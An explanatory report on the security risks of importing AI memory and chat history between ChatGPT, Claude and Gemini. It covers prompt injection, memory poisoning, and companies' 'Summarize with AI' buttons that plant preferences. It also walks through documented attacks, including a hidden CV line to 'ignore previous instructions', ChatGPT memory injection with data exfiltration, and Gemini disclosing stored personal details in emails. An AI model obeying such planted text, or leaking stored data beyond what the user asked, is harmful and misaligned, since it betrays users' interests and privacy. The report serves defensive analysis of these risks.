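# Security and liability risks of moving user data between AI services

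## How user data moves between AI services and what prompt injection is

AI data portability is the transfer of a user's personal data from one AI service to another, for example from OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The *source service* is the one the data leaves, and the *receiving service* is the one it enters. People transfer their data so that the new assistant starts with what the old one took months to collect, such as their job, their tastes and how they like answers laid out. The security risk is that the transferred text may contain instructions from a stranger, or that the data or the account permissions may end up with the wrong party. The liability risk is that nobody has settled who pays if either happens.

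### What an assistant holds, and how it reaches the model

Most assistants hold at least four kinds of data about a user: chat history, memory, uploaded files, and account settings such as language, location and age. *Chat history* is the record of past conversations. *Memory* is a shorter set of facts, preferences and standing instructions that the assistant stores and uses in later conversations. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes memory as the profile that the AI has built, as distinct from the raw transcripts. A Kentucky bill, *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (Kentucky General Assembly, 2026), groups prompts, histories, files, preferences and metadata under the term "contextual data".

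Very little user data sits in the model itself. A language model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) are fixed after training, and a conversation changes only the text the model receives. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on civil liberties online, describes how that text is put together. When a user types a question, software around the model adds earlier messages from the same conversation, either word for word or as a summary. It also adds the system prompt, a block of standing text that goes in with every question and can include the user's own preferences. It may add stored memories, account settings and passages from the user's documents. The model receives all of this together with the question, as its *context*.

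A person who asks for a dinner recipe may also be sending, without seeing it, a stored note about a nut allergy. When there are many stored notes, the software has to search them. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes chatbots that query a database of user data during a conversation and add the matches to that conversation. Loomba and Leong (2026) write in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an AI that seems to remember someone is reading selected notes.

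There are exceptions. A developer can train a model further on particular data, though Sampson and Bogen note that companies mostly do this for a field or a group of customers, not for one person. Some services also build user models, in which other AI systems compress a person's behaviour into a long string of numbers. It can be hard to tell what the numbers represent, and a user who exports all the readable text will presumably leave them behind.

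The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) is an organisation that works with companies and policymakers on portability. Its September 2026 paper *The shifting locus of AI portability* defines an *agent* as a model plus a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness includes the tools that run code or look things up, the memory that outlasts a single conversation, the user's files and workspace, and the guardrails that limit what the agent may do. It loads the context before the model runs, and it can check or change the output before the user sees it. Apart from the weights, the context is the model's only input. Personal data has therefore always been part of the agent, even when the product looked like a plain chatbot.

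DTI says it does not know exactly where in the agent the data is. Chat histories are manageable because services keep them in known places and a common format is feasible. The data that customises an agent is richer, and its location is much less clear. It could be in the harness, in a separate layer that defines the agent's behaviour, or in a store of its own that the user pages in and out. DTI also thinks the tight integration of model and harness makes the data harder to disentangle but gives a regulator a single company to hold to a rule.

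### Four routes out of a service

The simplest way to move user data between assistants is to paste in a summary. The receiving service supplies a prompt, which the user pastes into the old assistant. The old assistant writes out what it has stored, and the user pastes that answer into the new one. Claude and Gemini both have import features that work this way. The new assistant receives a model's description of the user rather than a copy of the underlying records. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new prompt forces ChatGPT to reveal everything it knows about you* warns that chatbot memory is prone to gaps and errors, which will carry over into the summary.

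A downloaded archive is more complete. OpenAI sends a ZIP file with the chat history and other account data, which can take up to seven days to arrive. If the user requests the export from ChatGPT's settings, the link expires after 24 hours and works only for someone signed in to the account that made the request. Anthropic's *How can I export my Claude data* gives the same time limit and sign-in rule. These checks protect the file only until it is downloaded. After that it is a readable record on a laptop or phone, and Tech and Social Cohesion points out that in a conflict zone it could become a liability at a checkpoint. To complete the move, the user uploads the file to the new service, and the instructions in Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* have the user carry out every step.

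A *connector* is a live link through which an assistant reads from another service or acts in it. The user approves it once, usually through OAuth, the common standard for granting an application an *access token*. This token is a digital credential that lets software use an account within set permissions, without the password. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a hypothetical memory "hub" that holds a person's conversations, summaries and tool logs. Different apps could read from and write to the hub through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. People would not have to copy data between apps themselves, but one bad entry from one app could reach all the others.

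The last route is to give an agent the user's own credentials and let it fetch what it needs. In March 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI)'s *A turning point for AI portability* reported that people were giving OpenClaw, a software agent, their local files and the credentials for their remote services. DTI called this "wildly insecure" but said people do it anyway because it is useful to them.

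| Route | What moves | Who authorises it | Does access continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted summary | A text that the old assistant writes about the user | The user, by copying and pasting each time | No |
| Downloaded archive | Chat history and account data, in a file | The user, by signing in to download and then uploading | No, but the file remains wherever the user saved it |
| Connector | Whatever the permission covers, sometimes in both directions | The user, once; the software then uses the permission by itself | Yes, until the permission lapses or someone revokes it |
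| Agent with credentials | Potentially anything those credentials open, plus the power to act | The user, once; the agent then selects what to fetch | Yes, until the user changes or cancels the credentials |

The last column matters most for security. With a pasted summary or an archive, the main risk is what the text contains, and the user can read it first. A connector or a credentialed agent adds a standing permission, which a thief can steal or an agent can misuse months after the user has forgotten about it.

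Some products don't fit one row. ThreadPort, a browser extension that TechRadar's *Hit your Claude limit?* reviewed, copies a single open conversation from one assistant into another when the user clicks a button. This resembles copy and paste, but the extension needs permission to read and insert messages on the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, and it keeps that permission after the click.

European data protection law also provides for direct transfer, in which the source service sends the data straight to the receiving service at the user's request. In March 2026, DTI judged that direct transfer was still a work in progress, with few exceptions, and doubted that technical difficulty could be the reason.

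### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Engineers fixed a version of this problem in older computer systems. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a caller who could produce the right tones could command the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) explains that a 1980s standard moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling into the phone no longer had any effect. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for data such as a name. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part is the command, so the database engine never executes the rest.

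Language models have no equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A model takes the text so far and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page all arrive as tokens in one sequence, and nothing marks which tokens are instructions and which are data. Developers can train a model to favour certain parts of the text, but this doesn't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the rest. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

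*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It is *indirect* when the text arrives inside a document, web page or other data, so the attacker doesn't need access to the AI system. David C's example is a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow that line as a command instead of treating it as data to be scored.

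Such an injection can end with the conversation. *Memory poisoning* lasts longer because the assistant stores a false or hostile memory that affects later conversations. Suppose a shared document contains a hidden sentence saying that the user's accountant has a new email address, and the assistant saves it. A month later, the user asks the assistant to send the accountant the tax papers, and it sends them to the attacker. The saved sentence is false but contains no command, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands could easily miss it. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, lists a similar attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of looking up documents and adding them to the context. This attack, called RAG poisoning, puts malicious data into the information sources that a model draws on, and a memory store is one such source.

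*Imported context*, meaning memory, chat history or files brought over from another service, is especially awkward to handle because some of it ought to work as instructions, whereas a model should obey nothing in a CV. Anthropic, for example, gives new customers an export prompt to ask their old assistant for their rules on tone, format and style, including any "always do X" or "never do Y". Ignoring every instruction in the import would defeat much of its purpose, but a service that follows them all will also follow any that somebody else planted at the source service.

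Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by scanning for injection attempts, training models to prioritise genuine instructions, and marking outside text as data. David C sees these as ways to lower the odds of a successful attack, and puts more weight on ordinary software limits on what a fooled model can do. He also cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, an assistant that reads emails from strangers should have no powers that one wouldn't give to those strangers.

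It's a good rule, but to apply it to imported memory, the receiving service would need *provenance*, a record of where each piece of data came from and how it changed. That record is usually missing. The text arrives under the user's name, though parts of it may come from web pages, shared files or the old assistant's guesses. ThreadPort adds a note at the top of a transferred chat to identify the assistant it started on, but the note is ordinary text that anyone could type.

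### The case for portability

The usual argument for encouraging these transfers despite such problems begins with switching. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* describes a worrying scenario in which a person has spent years adjusting an assistant's tone and building up a history with it, and can't try a rival without losing all that. DTI also argues that if one company alone holds rich personal data, rivals have almost no chance of competing. Chris Riley of DTI makes a further argument about control in Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, where he says the most important question in AI policy is whether people have a right to control the personal data that services use to personalise AI for them.

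Safety is also an argument for portability. Tech and Social Cohesion observes that ranking chatbots by safety is of little use to people who can't easily switch.

The current strength of the lock-in is less certain. DTI's scenario illustrates lock-in but does not measure it, and DTI itself reported in March 2026 that people were switching assistants over values and news events, sometimes on impulse. The Decoder described users leaving ChatGPT for Claude over a military contract. But companies and internet commenters were guiding these people through the available ways to transfer their data, so the episode may equally show that people leave when they have a workable way to take it with them.

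CDT shares the aim. DTI cites a June 2026 post by CDT's Kevin Bankston, "Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable", for the point that services could do more, especially on imports. CDT has also built Selective Memory, an open-source tool that runs on the user's own device, to make transfers more selective. It uses keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations in an exported ChatGPT or Claude file that touch on topics such as health, money or location. The user can then drop or redact them before uploading the rest. This addresses a real privacy problem but doesn't defend against prompt injection, because the rules flag sensitive content and a planted instruction may not contain any.

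Advocates of portability acknowledge the dangers. Under one of DTI's five principles, both parties to a direct transfer should vet each other's security, and *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) lists the lack of trust between services among the main obstacles. Advocates would disagree with a sceptic about whether services can answer three questions well enough, and these questions apply to every case. The first is who wrote the text, which could be the user, the old assistant, or someone who inserted a line into what either wrote. The second is who is requesting the data, because a source service may see only a valid login or token, and the party using it could be the user, the user's agent or a thief. The third is who is responsible for the harm when two companies, an agent's developer and the user all took part in the transfer.

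## Copying memory and chat history into Claude and Gemini

When a user moves their data into Claude or Gemini by hand, the receiving company knows which account supplied the text but has no sending service to ask who wrote it.

### The steps at Anthropic and Google

Copying another assistant's memory into Claude takes under a minute, according to Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over*. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* says that after the user pastes the text, Claude extracts the key information and stores it as individual memory entries, which the user can review in a memory panel. The user can also click a button to ask Claude in a new conversation what it learned. The feature is available on every plan from Free to Enterprise, so an employee could load memories from a personal chatbot into a company account. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns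 that Claude may not always incorporate the memories.

Google began rolling out its version on 26 March 2026, for personal accounts only, as Sanglaji announced in *Make the switch* (2026). The memory import differs from Claude's in its last step. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* reported that when the user presses "Add memory", Gemini opens a new chat with a message containing the pasted text and replies that it will remember the information. Android Authority's *Don't start from scratch* (2026), based on unreleased code from three days earlier, describes the button as telling Gemini to remember what follows. If so, text of unknown authorship reaches the model much as if the user had typed it and asked the model to remember it. Google may mark the text as imported in a way users can't see, but from the outside, this looks like the reverse of the usual advice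 to mark outside text as data.

Gemini can also import whole chat histories from .zip archives of up to 5 GB each, with a limit of five archives a day. The imported chats appear in the user's chat list with a special icon, and the user can search or continue them. Gemini imports only the text, leaving out project files and any images or files that the old app generated, according to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*.

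Continuing an old chat with a different model carries a security risk. The new model presumably receives the earlier messages as context, including any web page or email the user pasted in. If that text contains a hidden instruction that ChatGPT ignored, the new model could still follow it.

Google's help page explains how to download an archive from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it to Gemini. Anthropic's instructions for Claude offer only copy and paste. One summary of Kevin Bankston's June 2026 post for CDT says that no platform accepts an archive downloaded from a rival. This fits Claude but is wrong about Gemini, which had offered the feature for at least two months when the post came out.

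At launch, Google excluded users in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but it has since lifted the UK exclusion. On 29 April, Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced both imports for British users, and PPC Land noted that the footnote now excluded only business, enterprise and under-18 accounts. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported the same tools for Europe in general, so Google has probably lifted the EEA exclusion too. Google's help page still listed all three exclusions on 30 April, perhaps because nobody had updated it yet. Switzerland's status is unclear, because The Decoder does not mention it and Google's product page says only that availability varies. Google was still promoting the feature in November, in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026).

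### Anthropic's export prompt

Anthropic's prompt asks the old assistant for every memory it has stored about the user, plus any context it has learned from past conversations. The assistant should put everything in one block that is easy to copy, with each entry's date if available. The prompt lists what to cover, starting with the user's standing instructions, followed by personal details, projects, tools and corrections to the assistant's behaviour. The assistant should keep the user's exact words where possible and must not summarise, group or omit entries. It should then say whether the list is complete.

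Someone who is switching has good reason to want a complete, verbatim list, but the same wording would also suit an attacker. Suppose a company has used a "Summarize with AI" button to plant a line telling the assistant to always recommend its products. That line belongs in the first category, so the old assistant is supposed to copy it out, and it appears in the same list and format as the user's own request for short answers. The ban on summarising does help security in one way, because a user who reads the list will see the planted line in full, whereas a summary might have turned it into a vague preference for the company.

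It is doubtful that the old assistant can produce a complete list. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the long-term memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, from age to medical history, and chose unusual values that the assistants would be unlikely to guess. Using free accounts, they disclosed these details in ordinary conversations, deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory, and then asked each assistant what it knew.

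In the audit, an open question about what ChatGPT remembered produced 26 of the 83 attributes, while asking about each attribute by name produced about 59. For Gemini, the figures were 14 and 25. Anthropic's prompt is more forcefully worded than the audit's open question and lists topics, so it may well recover more. But its closing request for confirmation can't help much, because an assistant that failed to retrieve an entry can't detect that the entry is missing from its answer.

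### What survives the transfer

The pasted answer mixes facts the user stated with conclusions the old assistant drew. Anthropic's prompt requests both and does not ask the assistant to label them. The phrase "my words verbatim" is also somewhat misleading, because most of the saved entries may never have been the user's words.

The best evidence that ChatGPT saves most memories without being asked comes from Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They studied ChatGPT archives that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. Each archive recorded which conversation had produced a saved memory, so they could search the user's message just before it for requests such as "remember this", in several languages and with some allowance for typing errors. Only 4.64% of the 7,051 memory entries followed such a request. ChatGPT had saved the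 rest unprompted, typically as a note in the third person about what the "User" does or suffers from. A keyword search will miss some unusual phrasings, but it would have to miss a great many requests before unprompted entries were no longer the majority.

The archives therefore recorded some provenance. Messages had timestamps and speaker labels, and memory entries pointed back to a conversation. The pasted answer omits nearly all of this information. An uploaded archive contains more of it, but Google does not say how much Gemini keeps.

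| What the receiving service might want to know | Pasted answer (Claude, Gemini) | Uploaded archive (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording | The old assistant's version of it | The text of the chats |
| The date | Only if the old assistant has one and includes it | In the ChatGPT archive, for each message |
| Whether the user or the assistant wrote it | Lost, unless the wording gives it away | In the ChatGPT archive, as a label on each message |
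| Who wrote a passage that the user pasted into a chat | Lost | Lost, because the label names the user |
| The document it came from | Lost | Lost in most cases, because only chat text transfers |
| Proof that nobody changed it | None | None that Google describes |

The fourth row matters most for prompt injection. When a user pastes in a stranger's email, the archive files it under the user's messages, so even the more complete route doesn't distinguish the stranger's text from the user's.

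The last row concerns tampering. CDT's Selective Memory tool, which removes sensitive conversations before an upload, works only because people can edit the archive, and anyone else with access to the file can edit it too. If the user uploads a history again, Gemini overwrites the earlier imported chats, so an altered file would replace the clean copies. A signature from the source service would expose the change, but neither Anthropic nor Google mentions one. Tampering seems a smaller worry than text that was already bad when the old assistant stored it, because an attacker who can edit files on someone's computer usually has quicker ways to do harm.

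ChatGPT's archive may also have become less informative. By September 2026 OpenAI had replaced the list of saved entries with a "Memory Summary" as the default view, and as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the current export no longer contains memory entries. That would remove the link between a memory and the conversation it came from.

### Reviewing, filtering and deleting an import

Users have the best chance of catching a planted line before the import, while they can still see the text. Saved memories are often short enough to read. The 766 people in Zaman and Hoque's sample who had them averaged about nine entries each, though a single entry could hold several facts. Chat archives are much longer, and hardly anyone will read a whole one before uploading it. The median user had 75 conversations containing 427 prompts in total, and a quarter of users had at least 208 conversations.

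Claude users can check the imported information a second time in the memory panel. Anthropic's instructions put this review after the import and describe no approval step, so the entries are already active when the user first sees them. The second check is useful even for someone who read the pasted text carefully, because Claude extracts its own entries from that text and may change the meaning.

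The audit by Jarin and colleagues gives some reason to trust Claude's memory panel. After ordinary conversations, Claude's visible memory held 25.3% of the attributes, and asking about each attribute by name recovered the same share. An open-ended question about what Claude remembered recovered only 6.0%, so the panel is a better check than the button that starts a conversation about what Claude learned. Gemini's visible memory showed none of the attributes, but specific questions recovered 30.1% of them. The audit covered memory built up through conversation and did not test either import feature, but Gemini users may have the same difficulty seeing what an import left behind.

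Even a complete panel only helps users who can recognise a bad entry, and a false email address for a user's accountant looks much like the true one.

Anthropic also says that Claude focuses on work-related topics and may not keep imported personal details unrelated to work. It presents this as a way to make Claude a better collaborator and doesn't claim that it stops attacks. The filter should keep some private information out of memory, but it won't do much against an attacker who wants money, because accountants, suppliers and payment instructions are all work topics. In the audit, Claude stored 31.3% of attributes after ordinary conversations, the lowest share of the five assistants, but it stored every financial attribute.

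Google protects users mainly by letting them delete what they import. They can remove a single chat, or remove everything from one .zip file with one click. If an upload stops partway, Google notifies the user and recommends deleting the partial import before trying again. Claude's users can ask it to change or remove particular memories, but Anthropic's instructions don't describe a button that undoes a whole import. A bad archive is therefore easier to remove from Gemini, but only if the user notices the problem.

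Deletion has to remove both the chats and whatever the assistant derived from them. Jarin and colleagues tested this by deleting all chat history and saved memory, waiting 48 hours and questioning the assistants again. ChatGPT still disclosed the attribute it was asked about in 17.8% of answers on average, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. Lucky guesses about attributes with few possible values, such as gender, might explain part of the Gemini and Claude rates. Deletion seems to work fairly well for these two services, which have import features, at least on the free accounts of two invented people.

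### Health data, and Google's use of imported chats

People who move their chat history often move medical information with it. Zaman and Hoque used a language model, Llama 3.3, to classify 179,057 conversations from donated archives. It found personal health information in 21.31% of the conversations and 41.11% of the saved memory entries. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the model's classifications by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

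The second figure includes age, gender and occupation, which the researchers counted as health disclosures when they gave context to a health question. These make up 62% of the disclosures in memory. The model also gave each entry a risk score, and 81.69% scored "no risk", the grade for text without personal health data. At least 1,600 entries must therefore have counted as health disclosures under one measure and "no risk" under the other. By the risk scores, memory looks no worse than the conversations. About 3.6% of each received one of the two highest grades, which cover details such as a named hospital, a patient number or a stigmatised condition.

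In this sample alone, 256 memory entries and more than 6,500 conversations contain people's private information. Memory also drops the context of what a user said. Zaman and Hoque describe cases in which ChatGPT turned a question about a passing symptom into a lasting trait of the user. An export prompt that forbids omissions will request all such entries, including ones the user has forgotten or never knew about. Anthropic tells users they can change the prompt to leave out sensitive information, but this relies on the old assistant to judge what is sensitive. Deleting lines from the answer before pasting it is more reliable.

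The sample consisted of people on a crowdwork platform in four countries who knew how to export their data, so it was not typical of users everywhere. The memory results apply only to ChatGPT's older memory system.

Google's help page stated in April that the company uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training generative AI models, and this was still its policy in August. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google lists imported chats among the information users provide and says that its uses of this information extend to AI models. Human reviewers read some of the chats. Google advises people in the notice not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but this is hard to follow when uploading several years of conversations at once.

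Users can delete an import with one click from their activity page, where they can also change Keep Activity, the setting that governs whether Google trains on their data. Google deletes activity after 18 months by default, but it keeps chats that a reviewer has read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. It disconnects these chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. Anyone worried about training should change Keep Activity before uploading the archive.

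A chat history also contains information about other people, such as a colleague's illness or a friend's divorce, and they had no say in the transfer. Google asks users to upload only content they have the rights and permissions to use, which leaves users to work out whose consent they might need for an old conversation.

### Text the user never wrote

The danger of planted instructions depends on how often assistants are given text written by strangers. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Among those who used one at work, 39.3% had shared content they did not create, as had 34.9% of leisure users. For text alone, excluding documents and images, the figures were 33.6% and 30%. The survey took place in the summer of 2024, and people now give assistants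 far more to read, so today's numbers are probably higher. Nearly all of this material will be harmless, and the survey did not measure how often anyone uses it to plant instructions.

Jarin and colleagues tested whether pasted text ends up in memory. In this part of the audit, the invented person's first message was a pasted email or document containing personal details and words such as "remember". The next message asked for help with it, such as a summary or rewrite. The scenario assumes that the user wants this help and has no wish for the assistant to save anything.

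The share of attributes stored in memory was higher after the pasted text than after ordinary conversations for Copilot (65.1%, up from 39.8%), Claude (47.0%, up from 31.3%) and Gemini (44.6%, up from 33.7%). ChatGPT, which already stored most attributes, went from 80.7% to 84.3%. Judging by the published averages, Replika's share fell by about 12 percentage points. Claude stored no direct identifiers after ordinary conversations, but it stored half of them after the pasted text, including email addresses, phone numbers and legal names.

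Jarin and colleagues attribute the increase to the memory keywords, but their design doesn't quite establish this. The pasted text contained the keywords, but it also delivered the facts in one dense block instead of scattering them over ten or more messages. In a smaller pilot with 12 attributes, they added "remember that" to the ordinary conversations, and most assistants still stored less than they did from the pasted block. The format may therefore matter as much as the keywords. Either explanation would apply to imports, since a pasted memory export is also a dense block of facts and the user has explicitly asked the assistant to keep it.

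An assistant can also disclose information stored in its memory. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails on behalf of invented users and checked whether the messages contained stored details that nobody had mentioned in that conversation. Gemini disclosed the attribute in 31.9% of cases, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address and a mother's maiden name. The other assistants would not send emails on their own during the tests, so this result applies only to Gemini.

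Jarin and colleagues warn that attackers could use memory keywords in pasted text to plant malicious content. Neither they nor Zaman and Hoque report an attack through an import page in their audits. The pasted text in the experiment contained only details about the account's supposed owner, which an assistant has good reason to save. The old assistant might treat a command from a stranger or a false claim about the user's bank differently when deciding what to store, and so might Claude or Gemini when processing the import.

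## Companies that plant memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers reported that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A visitor who clicked for a summary also sent their assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning. Someone who later switches assistants could transfer the company's instruction as if it were their own preference.

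### How a link fills in the prompt

Most major assistants accept a prompt through a web address. The link consists of the site's address, "?q=" and the prompt text, and opening it puts that text in the message box. The feature has ordinary uses. For example, people had used it to make Copilot their browser's search engine, according to *Copilot Web App* (Jeloudev, 2025), a complaint on a Microsoft forum that the links no longer filled the box.

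A "Summarize with AI" button is a link of this kind. Its prompt contains a request for the page summary the visitor wanted, followed by text that serves the company. One prompt that Microsoft found includes an instruction to treat a financial blog as the assistant's "go-to source" on cryptocurrency and finance from then on. Others promote a health service, an event-planning service and a security vendor. The most aggressive ones contain whole paragraphs of marketing copy. The visitor still gets the summary, so nothing seems wrong.

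Whether these instructions run automatically on a click, as Microsoft describes, depends on the product and the date. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) showed that ChatGPT used to submit the text by itself, using a link that ended "save it in my memory". In July 2025 OpenAI told Tenable it had added protections, which use a browser signal indicating whether a request came from another site.

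The Claude website fills in the box and waits for the user to press Enter. However, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) found that an attacker could hide part of the text in the box while Claude still read it, a flaw Anthropic has fixed. Oasis Security, Luz's employer, also found that Claude's desktop app sent the text without waiting. Copilot's links normally wait for Enter too, according to United Nations University, but the security firm Varonis found a way to skip that step. Varonis' *CoSnitch* reports that Microsoft shipped patches in August 2026 and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

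Many users therefore had a chance to read the prompt before sending it, but someone who has just clicked a button for a summary will probably press Enter without reading to the end.

### What Microsoft searched and counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI services in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in the study's introduction) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, legal services, software and recipes. Microsoft doesn't say how many people received or clicked the links. It says every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers, but it doesn't name the companies.

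Microsoft also published queries that other organisations can use to search their own email and Teams messages for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted", "future" or "cite". If the researchers searched in a similar way, that would help explain why every prompt they found contained an instruction to remember something. They would have missed prompts that planted a claim in other words, and buttons whose links nobody had emailed. The number of companies trying this is probably higher than 31, but nobody can say how common the practice is without the total number of links reviewed.

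The researchers traced the trend to free tools. One is CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding such buttons to a website. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026) also names AI Share Button URL Creator, which generates the links. The tools' promoters market the technique as search engine optimisation for language models, a way to "build presence in AI memory". Some of the 31 companies may have installed a plugin without thinking of it as an attack.

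### Attempts and effects

A link in an email shows what a company tried to plant in an assistant's memory, but not whether anyone clicked it, whether the assistant stored the entry, or whether a later answer changed. Microsoft gives no success rate and says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

The study's most alarming examples are hypothetical. It opens with a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a planted memory. The line that follows, "This isn't a thought experiment", is true of the attempts to plant memories but not of the finance chief. The stories of a bankrupt small business and a misinformed parent are also invented. The closest thing to an observed effect is a demonstration with a made-up productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots, in which the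 assistant's memory lists the site as a preferred source. The evidence shows only that at least one assistant would store such an entry when the researchers tried it.

Microsoft writes that "in multiple cases" it could no longer reproduce behaviours that people had reported earlier in its own product. It doesn't specify the behaviours or say which change stopped them. It lists four safeguards for Copilot and its other AI services: filtering known injection patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, letting users see and control stored memories, and monitoring for new attacks. Separating outside content should work better against instructions hidden in a web page than against these buttons, because the buttons put a company's text in the user's own message.

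Copilot's memory was also still vulnerable when the study came out. According to Varonis's findings, as reported by Fame Systems, hidden instructions on a web page could add entries to Copilot's memory when it summarised the page, and those entries remained after a password change. Microsoft partly fixed the flaw in February 2026 and completed the fix on 18 August.

### False memories in ChatGPT since 2024

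Soon after assistants gained a memory feature, researchers had shown that outsiders could write to it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a 2024 post on a security blog, tested three ways to do this. In the first, the user mentioned a connected Google Doc in a conversation, and ChatGPT saved each bullet point in the document as a memory. An uploaded image also worked. Web browsing failed at first because ChatGPT read the page but did not save anything. It worked a few times when the page asked for a picture and a new memory together. A planted instruction could also delete all of the user's memories.

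OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. The blogger then built a more harmful version, in which the planted memory made ChatGPT send every later message to an outside server by hiding it in the address of an invisible image. OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac app in September 2024, but web pages and documents could still write memories, as Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* pointed out at the time.

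OpenAI has since closed several specific attack routes. It used a separate model without access to the user's memories to do the browsing. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reported that an attacker could get around this by leaving a comment under a news article and waiting for someone to ask for a summary. The vulnerability was still unfixed when Tenable's timeline ended in March 2025.

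SecurityWeek reported that by late 2025, ChatGPT normally couldn't use its memory in a chat that also used connectors, which should block the simplest form of the Google Doc trick. Zvika Babo of the security firm Radware got around this restriction with a shared file that planted rules in memory. OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The 2024 demonstrations are therefore poor evidence of what works on ChatGPT today, but people kept finding new attacks after OpenAI fixed earlier ones.

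### One planted preference, from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini

A ChatGPT user might click the summary button on the financial blog and move to Claude or Gemini some months later. Some steps in this sequence have good evidence, but the sequence as a whole is an inference.

| Step | Evidence | Where someone could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The button puts the blog's request in the user's message | Documented: Microsoft found such links | The user reads the prompt before sending it |
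| ChatGPT stores the blog as a trusted source | Demonstrated by researchers for similar text; inferred for this user | ChatGPT declines to save it, or the user notices the new memory |
| ChatGPT lists the entry in reply to the export prompt | Inferred, because the prompt requests every memory | Nobody checks here, though ChatGPT may leave the entry out by accident |
| The user pastes the list into the new service | The procedure is documented; the planted line's presence is inferred | The user reads the list and deletes the line |
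| Claude or Gemini saves it as the user's preference | Inferred | The receiving service filters it, or the user finds it afterwards |
| The new assistant favours the blog | Inferred | The user asks why it recommends the blog |

The second step disguises the entry most. The button's prompt contains a conspicuous command that a filter could search for, but once ChatGPT has stored the request, it may read something like "User considers this blog the go-to source for finance", in the third-person style of many ChatGPT memories. The export then lists that sentence among the user's real preferences, and the new service has no record of the button, so the sentence looks like the user's own wish.

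Changes to ChatGPT's memory make this step harder to predict. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original saved memories relied on strong cues such as the word "remember", which may be why the marketers' prompts use so many of them. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn memories from past chats without such cues. Those chats include the button's message, recorded as the user's own, so the process could save the blog to memory even if ChatGPT ignored the original request. It might also drop the blog as irrelevant.

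The user may first notice the entry when ChatGPT saves it, because OpenAI says the assistant tells people when it adds or changes a saved memory. A background process may save one without any notice. Checking later is less reliable. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the memory summary can omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. Deleting the chat in which the user clicked the button doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. A user could reasonably believe the entry about the blog was gone and still export it.

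The pasted list is a better place to look for planted memories, as with any import. A list of about 26 entries, the average among 80 ChatGPT users in a study described in Columbia Journalism Review, takes only a few minutes to read. Mem, which also accepts summaries from other assistants, tells users to review the text before they paste it, but Google's instructions don't. Reading the list helps most when a planted entry is out of character. Someone who never cooks will wonder about a favourite recipe site, but someone who reads about finance may assume they once praised the finance blog on the list.

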